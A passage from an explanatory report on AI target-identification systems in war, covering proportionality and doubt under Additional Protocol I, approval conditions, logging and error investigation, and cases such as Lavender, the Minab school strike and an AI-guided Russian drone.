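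The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. To apply it, a commander has to estimate how many civilians are near the target, and wrong labels distort that estimate. Suppose the system marks five people in a courtyard as hostile. Other intelligence confirms that one is a fighter, but the only evidence against the other four is the system's label, which is right 28 per cent of the time. On average, about three of those four are not hostile, yet the COP shows no civilians in the courtyard. A COP that is 80 per cent complete also leaves out 250 of the example district's 1,250 people and vehicles, and some of the missing people may be indoors beside the target.

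Proportionality concerns harm to people near a lawful target, so it does not excuse an attack on someone wrongly labelled as a lawful target. Whether the attacker broke the law depends instead on what they knew, what they could have checked and how much doubt remained.

### How much doubt forbids an attack

No article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets an acceptable error rate for identifying targets. The articles had to cover rifles, bombers and weapons not yet invented, and they place duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, using words such as "feasible", "doubt" and "excessive". States commonly read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. On that reading, a drone crew with an hour to decide must check more than a pilot with ten seconds.

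A numerical threshold would also have been hard to set. Under a rule requiring 95 per cent accuracy, the example system would have passed if accuracy meant its detection rate, but failed if it meant the share of its hostile labels that are correct. The rule would also have had to specify the base rate of hostile people and vehicles, which changes from street to street.

Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. Read literally, Article 50 protects a person whenever any doubt remains, and in a city some doubt nearly always remains. When the UK ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. In the Galić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was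 reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person was a combatant. The US Department of Defense long rejected a legal presumption, then revised its Law of War Manual in 2023 to say that commanders must presume people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

The Red Cross, in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, accepts that targeting decisions cannot meet a criminal trial's standard of proof. It asks for as much certainty as someone could reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Some military lawyers also let the required certainty vary, so that a soldier under fire may act on weaker evidence than a crew watching a parked van.

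The man in the earlier example, whose two cues gave a 38 per cent chance that he was hostile, is more likely to be a civilian than not, and none of these readings would allow an attack on him. At 91 per cent the readings may differ, because about nine of every 100 such people would not be hostile, and whether that leaves "substantial" doubt is a matter of judgement.

The duty to verify applies separately. If watching for another minute would raise certainty from 91 per cent to 99 and endanger nobody, Article 57 calls for the extra minute, even if a lawyer thinks 91 per cent is enough. An approver should therefore not rely only on a fixed threshold drawn from a legal view. A lawyer should also see the table of losses in any software that works like NATO's identification process, because whoever sets those losses decides how much doubt about a person's status the software will ignore. In the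 earlier illustration, halving the loss for a wrong hostile label lowered the threshold from about 90 per cent to 82.

### Who approves what

Several people sign for such a system, and each of them answers a narrower question than outsiders tend to assume.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Government lawyers | Would the law forbid some or all uses? |
| Policy approval | Ministers or senior officials | Does the state want a system of this kind? |
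| Release to units | The officer accountable for its safety | Does the assurance case cover the stated conditions? |
| Use in an operation | The commander, with a legal adviser | Where, for how long and for what? |
| A particular attack | Whoever the rules of engagement name | Is this target lawful now? |

The legal review under Article 36 can end in conditional approval. Article 51 forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, and whether a detector makes a weapon indiscriminate in this way depends partly on who else is present. A review based on trials in a district full of fighters would not be valid for a district with few, because a much larger share of the hostile labels would be wrong there. Lawyers also have to decide whether an unarmed drone that only produces labels is a "means of warfare". If its labels will help choose targets, it is prudent to review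 it as one.

The US conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 adds requirements for autonomy. The edition of 25 January 2023 still appears to be in force, and Sari (2026) cites it in a working paper on target selection by autonomous weapons. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define those levels or require a person to approve each shot. As Outlook India points out, the existence of the policy doesn't establish how much human involvement any particular US system has.

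The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from a group of very senior officials before development starts and again before units receive them. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, does not need this approval. ANSR's payload, which DARPA describes only as "gated by human on-the-loop", could be either type. It would probably be exempt only if the drone had to wait for a person to select the target.

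The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it might not cover a drone that labels people hostile and passes the labels to an artillery unit. That drone's errors could kill as many people as an armed drone's. Whoever approves an unarmed system has to set their own conditions to cover this risk.

Britain's published policy, from 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but allows this involvement to consist of setting the system's limits in advance. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that British defence officials are considering dropping a requirement that humans always choose the targets. No public decision appears to have followed. Dropping the requirement would bring practice closer to the looser reading of the 2022 policy, so the published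 wording might not have to change.

NATO members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability is the most useful to an assurer because it calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout the system's life. Governability covers the ability to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and NATO attached no thresholds to them.

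### The definition agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block any decision. On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, an expert group under the convention adopted a report that describes lethal autonomous weapons. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the description covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. Sari quotes similar wording from the group's chair, which refers specifically to intervention by "a human operating the system".

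The three verbs in the definition probably all have to apply. A drone that identifies people but leaves the shooting to others would fall outside it, as would one whose operator confirms each target, however quickly. Most of the evidence in this field concerns systems that label people for somebody else to act on, and the September text would do little to regulate those systems.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report from the talks also affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on late changes, and the final version dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

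Those last deletions directly affect assurance, because the July draft would have required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and to be tested in realistic and variable surroundings. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a later meeting that the agreed measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This is a weaker requirement, since someone can understand a detector's behaviour well and still find that it performs badly. NATO's members had already accepted reliability and traceability as principles, so an American or British approver should hold a system to a higher standard than the UN text.

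### The November conference

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a treaty, but the convention's parties did not agree to this at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group instead received a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said the decision meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

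Reports of how many states want binding rules vary because they count different things. In September, 76 states, 70 of them voting members, supported moving to negotiations under the convention. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports support from around 100 states at the November conference, with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The size of the majority hardly matters under the convention, which requires consensus. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country without it.

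For an approver, nothing changes before 2028 at the earliest. Existing law and national policy decide the matter until then.

### The dispute over binding limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that accuracy is only part of the problem. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it writes that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Without that knowledge, a commander cannot judge whether a person has surrendered or whether children have entered the area. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can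 trigger, or whose target profile represents people.

For autonomous weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC would allow only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing. The ICRC's example of a target this would rule out is a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which stops being a lawful target when it goes back to carrying passengers. Since 2021 the organisation has also asked states to keep autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present.

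Under this proposal, no testing would be needed to decide the question for the example district. The system there recognises adults on foot, cars and vans. None of these is a military objective by nature, so autonomous attacks on them would be unlawful at any false-alarm rate. Searching for them would still be allowed.

At the September meeting that prepared the conference, Austria also warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. If each state decides for itself what "appropriate" judgement means, one ally may reject a system that another flies over the same city. Austria said that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the open issues.

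Russia answered at the same meeting that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it sees no convincing case for further bans. It claimed that such weapons could considerably reduce harm and wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility over human judgement. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, reports that the US delegation objected in an earlier round that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term, not a legal requirement.

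States that say existing law is enough have reasons beyond self-interest. The existing rules already forbid attacks on civilians by any means, and they don't depend on a definition that engineers can design around. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* notes that many people consider the rival phrase "meaningful human control" vague and impractical. A ban on machines that target people would also apply to a future machine that made fewer mistakes than an exhausted soldier, and more civilians would be harmed as a result. But states that rely on existing law must be able to show that their own reviews work, and they seldom publish them. It is also odd to rely on the duty to verify targets while removing reliability from the text.

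Others oppose limits because they expect enemies to ignore them. One British official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". This argument is strong mainly because of jamming. A drone that must wait for a person's approval is useless once its radio link fails, which happens constantly in Ukraine. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at Notre Dame, writes in Salon that autonomy lets drones keep going under jamming and could cut the number of people needed to fly them. She worries that these incentives will push aside human decisions about proportionality and sparing non-combatants. A government at war may feel that it has no right to ask its soldiers to accept heavier losses to keep a person at the controls.

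Jamming mostly justifies autonomy after a person has picked the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says that operators of its newer interceptor drones choose the target and order the engagement, and the drone then does the rest. This keeps most of the benefit of autonomy under jamming. Interceptors also meet few civilians in the sky. In a street, an army whose drones chose their own targets from labels that are right 28 per cent of the time would waste nearly three-quarters of its munitions and kill people it had no reason to fight. An army loses much less by keeping target selection with people when the system is that inaccurate, and loses more as the system improves.

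A supplier can also impose limits. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that the AI company Anthropic let it use the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two exclusions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the best models at the time were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, although he thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He said that the company had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

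The department replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that no company could dictate its operational decisions. It then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged that decision in court. The two sides seem to have disagreed less about reliability than about who decides when a system is reliable enough. Neither appears to have published test results for the use in question, so the dispute is poor evidence of how well a language model would identify targets. The dispute does give buyers a reason to check a supplier's terms before building a system around its model.

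### One system, two decisions

Suppose a unit asks to use the example system both to choose which parts of the district to search first and to support attacks. Of the system's 68 hostile labels, 19 are correct.

For the first purpose, the individual labels matter less than where they cluster. If the district is divided into 25 blocks, each 100 metres square, and the 980 non-hostile entities are spread evenly, each block will get about two false hostile labels on average. If the 20 hostile entities are concentrated in four blocks, five in each, those four will average nearly seven hostile labels. A unit that searches every block with five or more hostile labels will, on average, search about 3.8 of the four right blocks and one wrong one. About four in five of its searches will therefore be in blocks that contain fighters, although only 28 per cent of the hostile labels are right.

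This works only under those assumptions. If the 20 fighters spread out, with one in nearly every block, the counts will hardly differ between blocks. False labels may also cluster, for example on a building site if the detector mistakes drills for rifles. The approver should ask for the block scores from trials, including trials with a building site and a market. She can still reasonably approve the system, because a wrong choice wastes only flying time and a search by camera is not an attack under the Protocol. It is one way to do the verification that Article 57 requires.

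For the second purpose, a label that is wrong 72 per cent of the time leaves doubt by any lawyer's standard, so nobody may attack on the label alone. The unit may propose to combine the label with other evidence. Since the odds that a marked person is hostile are 19 to 49, that evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 23 to raise the probability to 90 per cent, and about 255 to raise it to 99 per cent. Another independent cue as strong as the earlier rifle report, which had a ratio of 10, would raise it to only 80 per cent.

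The label adds little if the other evidence is strong enough to justify the attack without it. Otherwise, the attack depends on the label, which is the weakest part of the case. A reviewer swayed by the red symbol may also count his own impression as independent confirmation. The approver should therefore refuse to allow the label in any target file, even if the attack doesn't openly rely on it.

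If a better detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.02 per cent, 99 per cent of its hostile labels would be right, and lawyers could seriously debate whether it could be used in a supporting role. They would still have to ask whether the person labelled hostile was taking part in hostilities at that moment.

### Conditions an approver can set

The value of approving a system for one purpose depends on the conditions attached. States have agreed on some of these in principle. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records that the expert group called for adequate training and for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations. A later draft, which Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep, added that only a human should be able to change a system's targets and mission parameters, and that someone must be able to deactivate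 it. The US directive requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else to break off or request operator input.

Applied to the example, with invented values, the approval might read:

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Inside the marked boundary of the district; no other district without new local data |
| Duration | 14 days, then the approval lapses unless the approver renews it |
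| Entity types | Adults on foot, cars and vans |
| Permitted uses | Choosing blocks to search; cueing a second look by camera |
| Forbidden uses | Target files; raids or arrests on the label alone |
| Lost communications | No new hostile labels reach the COP; old ones expire after 10 minutes; the drone finishes its route or returns |
| Payload | None fitted |
| Changes | A new detector, camera or map suspends the approval until testers have repeated the agreed tests |
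| Authority | Only the named approver may widen any entry |

The time limit is needed because the base rate changes. If most of the fighters leave and only five hostile entities remain among the 1,000, the share of hostile labels that are correct drops from 28 to about 9 per cent. The software has no fault, and nothing on the screen shows the drop. A renewal date ensures that somebody reassesses who is still in the district.

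Raids and arrests are banned because of the harm a second look can do to the person being checked. Watching a shopkeeper on camera for thirty seconds does him very little harm, but soldiers at his door at night may frighten him into doing something that gets him shot.

Lost communications are the hardest case for an armed drone. The 2012 edition of the US directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost its link must not select targets that no operator had chosen. That prevents the worst outcome, but even when an operator chose the target before the link failed, somebody must call off the attack if the target surrenders. This is impossible if the drone cannot recognise surrender and has no link to anyone who can. An approver could set a short limit on the time between a person's decision and the strike, or allow attacks without a link only on objects such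 as tanks. Leaving the weapon off the drone is simpler and requires no proof about software.

The condition on permitted uses is the easiest to write but also to break, because TAK's basic messages have no field for "search only", and a soldier in another unit who sees the red symbol may not know that the approval exists. The approver can ask the developer to make the system send an outlined block marked for searching instead, with no hostile symbol on any person inside it. The labels would stay on the drone or with the search team. Another unit could still misread the outline as a reason to shell the whole block, so the message should also include how many of the blocks the system marks turn out to contain no fighters.

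## Monitoring the system in use and investigating errors

Suppose the unit gets its approval for the example district, and on the ninth day soldiers break down a shopkeeper's door because the drone labelled him hostile. The approval forbade raids based on the label alone. An investigator has to find out why the software labelled him hostile and why the soldiers acted on the label. She can only do this if the system and the unit were already keeping the right records.

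### What to record

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original images and other sensor data, with times | Whether the camera had a clear view of the man and what he carried |
| Versions of the detector, tracker and map, with all settings | Whether the same software makes the same mistake on the same images |
| Track history, including matches the software rejected | Whether the label came from somebody else's track |
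| Every label change, with its time, cues and probability | Which evidence turned "suspect" into "hostile" |
| What the operator's screen showed, and for how long | Whether he could have noticed the error |
| What the operator decided, and who else used the label | Whether people stayed within the approved uses |
| Warnings, and the name of anyone who overrode one | Whether somebody skipped a check, and why |

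An investigator needs the software version to reproduce the error, because the developers may have changed the detector several times since it occurred. She also needs the settings, including any table of losses the software used to choose labels.

The operator's screen needs to be recorded separately because it often shows less than the drone's camera captured. An investigator who watches the full video may blame the operator for missing something that was outside the small crop on his screen.

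A 256-gigabyte card can hold video from more than 800 flights of 20 minutes each, at 2,000 kilobits a second, or 300 megabytes per flight. But if a drone crashes or is shot down, the card is lost with it, and the enemy may recover it. The developer should therefore encrypt the card and have the drone send the most important log entries by radio. If a flight produces 500 label changes of 400 bits each, sending them takes 200 seconds on a link that carries 1 kilobit a second. This is feasible, though the map also needs that link.

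### Tracing an error to a step

With these records, the investigator can work through the shopkeeper's case in order:

1. **Reproduce the label.** She runs the stored images through the stored version of the software. If the label comes out differently, some setting or input is missing from the record.
2. **Check the sensing.** If a rested person cannot tell from the original images what the shopkeeper was carrying, the camera did not supply enough information.
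3. **Check the identity.** If the images clearly show a broom and the detector reported a rifle, the detector was wrong. If he really had a rifle, because he guards his shop, the fault lies in what the software inferred from it.
4. **Check the fusion.** The rifle may have belonged to another man whose track crossed his, or the software may have counted one sighting three times.
5. **Check the age of the evidence.** The label may have been reasonable a week earlier and never rechecked.
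6. **Check the human review.** She compares what the operator saw with what he decided, and how long he took.
7. **Check the approval.** If the message did not mark the label as valid only for searches, the soldiers may not have known that they were breaking a rule.

An investigator shouldn't stop at the first fault. The British inquiry into the loss of an RAF Tornado in 2003 is a good model. An American Patriot missile battery had shot the jet down near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew. The inquiry found that the battery's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were too broad and that the jet's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked its normal links to other units, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Correcting any one of these problems might have saved the Tornado.

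### Signs of decline

Most errors never lead to an incident such as a broken door, so the unit also has to watch for signs that the system is getting worse. The simplest sign is how often operators correct it, but this also depends on the operators. In the earlier example, a careful reviewer rejected 40 of the 68 hostile labels and a lax one rejected 17. If rejections fall from 40 to 17, the detector may have improved or the reviewer may have become less careful. The total number of hostile labels helps to show which. A careful reviewer would reject only 17 if the detector produced about 39 in all. If it still produces 68, the reviewer has probably become less careful.

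A rising number of "unknown" labels can be a sign that the drone has left its assured region. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 entities are normally labeled "unknown", with a standard deviation of 15 between flights. An alert at 145, three standard deviations above normal, would catch a sudden fault such as a cracked lens but miss a slow drift to 120. The average of nine flights has a standard deviation of only 5 if the flights are independent, so the unit can set a second alert at an average of 115 to catch such a drift.

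Disagreement between sensors can also indicate a fault. If two drones that watched the same people gave them different labels 4 per cent of the time in trials but 12 per cent this week, at least one of them probably has a problem. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are working properly, since drones with the same detector tend to make the same mistakes.

None of these signs reliably reveals missed fighters, so the unit needs to check a random sample of the people whom the system did not mark. If a fault leaves eight of the 20 hostile entities unmarked, a check of 100 unmarked people has about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Repeating the check on four flights with the same fault raises the chance to 97 per cent. This assumes that the checkers can recognise a fighter, which may require a patrol that knows the street.

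### When approval should stop

The approval in the example already lapses after 14 days and on any change of detector, camera or map. It should also stop at once in some other cases:

- Somebody attacks or detains a person because of a label.
- A random check finds more errors than the agreed limit.
- An alert stays on for more than an agreed number of flights.
- Too many flights lack a usable log, because nobody can then tell whether the other limits hold.

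The approver has to set the thresholds for suspending the system in advance, because a unit in the middle of an operation will always have a reason to continue. Only the approver should be able to lift a suspension.

Commanders may object that an automatic stop could leave a patrol without warning of danger when it most needs it. The unit can reduce this risk by suspending only the labels. As long as the drone can still fly safely, it can keep sending pictures, so soldiers could still see around corners.

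### Errors that nobody counts

After an attack, the unit often learns only that the weapon hit the place it was aimed at, so the correct denominator for the error rate is the number of sites that somebody checked. Suppose ten of 100 attacks strike people whom the system wrongly labelled hostile, and investigators visit 20 of the sites, chosen at random. They will find about two errors. Dividing two by the 20 sites visited gives an error rate of 10 per cent, whereas dividing it by all 100 attacks gives only 2 per cent.

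The undercount can be much larger. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 sites of coalition air strikes in northern Iraq and reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2017 that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. They worked in only a few areas, so the figure may not hold for the whole campaign, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. In August 2021, American commanders described a drone strike in Kabul as a success. The Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children, only after journalists had investigated.

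Those errors did not depend on AI labels, but they show that an army can be wrong about its own accuracy for years. A low count of reported errors is therefore poor evidence that an AI system works.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used two data systems to help find targets in Gaza. According to NDTV, Habsora (the Gospel) identifies buildings and other infrastructure, while Lavender identifies people. NDTV cites a report in *The Guardian* that Lavender marked 37,000 potential targets.

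The most specific claims come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said analysts had manually checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's results and found about 90 per cent correct, and that the army then authorised wide use of its lists. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

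If the 90 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. In a population of 2.3 million, that is a false-alarm rate of only 0.16 per cent. A larger sample wouldn't remove all the uncertainty in the 90 per cent figure, because the analysts checked the machine against intelligence files that may contain the same mistakes. A link to Hamas also doesn't by itself make a person a lawful target.

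The army disputes this account. In 2024 it said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. Outlook India reports that the army still says human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

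Both sides agree that software helped to compile information on targets. They disagree about how much weight its output carried and how much checking followed. The army's description of its procedure does not refute the claim about time, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally approved it.

If the officers are right, the identity step failed for about one name in ten, and the review could not catch most of those errors because checking the target's sex removes only wrongly marked women. Some officers also said they had bombed houses after the target had left, a failure to update his position. No comparable error figure for the Gospel appears to be public. Without the army's logs, outsiders cannot trace any particular death to either system.

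### Maven in Iran and the school in Minab

The American war with Iran is a better-documented case. According to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the Maven Smart System to organise intelligence and propose targets. Officials told Bloomberg that much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, now took minutes, according to a summary in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

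On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* reports that UN investigators cite a local prosecutor's count of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils.

There is strong evidence that the US was responsible. The Trump administration at first blamed Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have. According to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US official and another person familiar with the targeting said the Pentagon's initial investigation pointed to a US strike, probably because of an intelligence error.

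The best-supported cause is an outdated record. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and Just Security notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guard still used other buildings on the block. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the site. Commercial satellite pictures showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and children's markings in 2018. An American analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

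People reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. A database that stored only the date of the last review would have made the entry look current. The entry needed the date of the evidence behind its classification, just as a symbol on the COP does.

The targeting staff reportedly used satellite pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But pictures of that age would date from about 2019, and the walls and the football pitch had already appeared in commercial images by then. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it.

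The role of AI is less clear. Officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg listed overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with old imagery, a rushed process and cuts in staff who protect civilians. Some Central Command personnel had apparently expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. But Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school, and NDTV says that public reporting has not established that AI selected it. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If Palantir is right, the staff were relying on Maven for a check that the company had never agreed to provide.

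Three of CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different alerts. Better software might have saved the school if no alert appeared, but more alerts would probably not have helped if people ignored the existing ones.

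Human review and approval seem to have failed in either case. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the site before the strike, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. There was little time for checks at a pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but analysts could have checked a fixed building long before. In one 40-hour week, 25 analysts could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets.

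Nothing in these accounts suggests that a camera or an image detector misidentified the school, so the Minab strike is not evidence of how accurate detectors are. One strike is also too few to estimate an error rate for the 13,000 targets. Critics claim that overreliance on AI also caused other mistaken strikes, but no public investigation has yet examined them in similar detail.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September 2026 a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work. The mission's conclusion concerns legal responsibility and doesn't settle how much Maven contributed.

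### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that station and that its software then chose the exact aim point, most likely propane tanks.

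Several pieces of evidence support this, and each leaves something open. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists most of them.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering them by radio | A drone on a preset route would look the same |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The drone could analyse images on board | It might have used the computer only to navigate |
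| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could follow landmarks | How it chose an aim point |
| Code that reveals the types of target | Developers had trained it to recognise and attack such objects | What it recognised on 6 July |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points to the missing antennas. The code is the strongest evidence. The investigators could read it because the module was unencrypted, but they have not published it. Reporters saw the modules of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account.

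*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. This points to a failure in flying or obstacle avoidance, so the deaths may have had nothing to do with recognition. A more accurate detector would have found the propane tanks and might have caused a larger explosion at a place where civilians buy fuel.

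People decided to attack the station. Local air-defence officials say Russia has aimed its tests at pumps and tanks at petrol stations and at military recruitment centres. If the station was not a military objective, people made the error when they approved the attack, before the drone took off. Onboard software could then have prevented an unlawful attack only by calling it off.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U drone may choose its targets with less human direction. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Early examples carried a radio relay, according to Calibre Defence, so an operator may have been able to intervene. Salon reports that variants recovered in late 2025 lacked the communications equipment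 that would suggest operator control.

Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, infers from this equipment and the drones' behaviour that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. She describes drones that select targets independently and groups that coordinate using visual markings on the aircraft. She draws on open sources and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Parts recovered from wreckage can show what a drone could do, but not which object it chose on a given flight.

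The record of harm is also unclear. In April, Bondar wrote that Russia was still developing its use of the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". In August, she told *The New York Times* that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with self-targeting AI. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries or undocumented deaths. Too little information is public to tell whether sensing, identification or the choice of search area went wrong.

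### Evidence of benefit

Supporters can fairly argue that these cases attract attention because they went badly, and that software may have prevented errors that nobody reported. Some experts whom Kramer cites go further and want weapons to have AI because a drone, unlike an artillery shell, can check what it is about to hit and refrain from striking. This is plausible for a weapon that recognises civilians and is instructed to turn away, but investigators say the drones in Zaporizhzhia were instructed to find propane tanks.

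The most specific reported benefit comes from a function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify the target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Nobody has published how many there were, how many were false alarms or whether any strike was called off as a result. The Decoder describes a similar proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check should catch errors like targeting a school that operates openly, if someone has time to read the alert.

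Military identification systems should also help reduce friendly fire, because friendly units can report their own positions. No public data from these wars appear to compare friendly-fire incidents, or warnings about nearby civilians, with and without AI labels.

### The offices that investigate

Fewer people are now available to collect such figures. The US Defense Department had set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but ProPublica reports that the department dissolved the civilian-protection mission in 2025, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority. The remaining civilian-harm teams are supposed to map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their absence from the Minab review therefore removed a check before the strike, and cuts to these teams probably make mistakes harder to find afterwards.

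The head of Central Command told Congress that the command was focusing on reducing civilian harm, and it held a symposium on the subject in October 2026. But the Pentagon had not released its Minab report by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays an earlier CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

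According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months, while Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. In October the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing, and by that account the 30 days would not begin until it ended.
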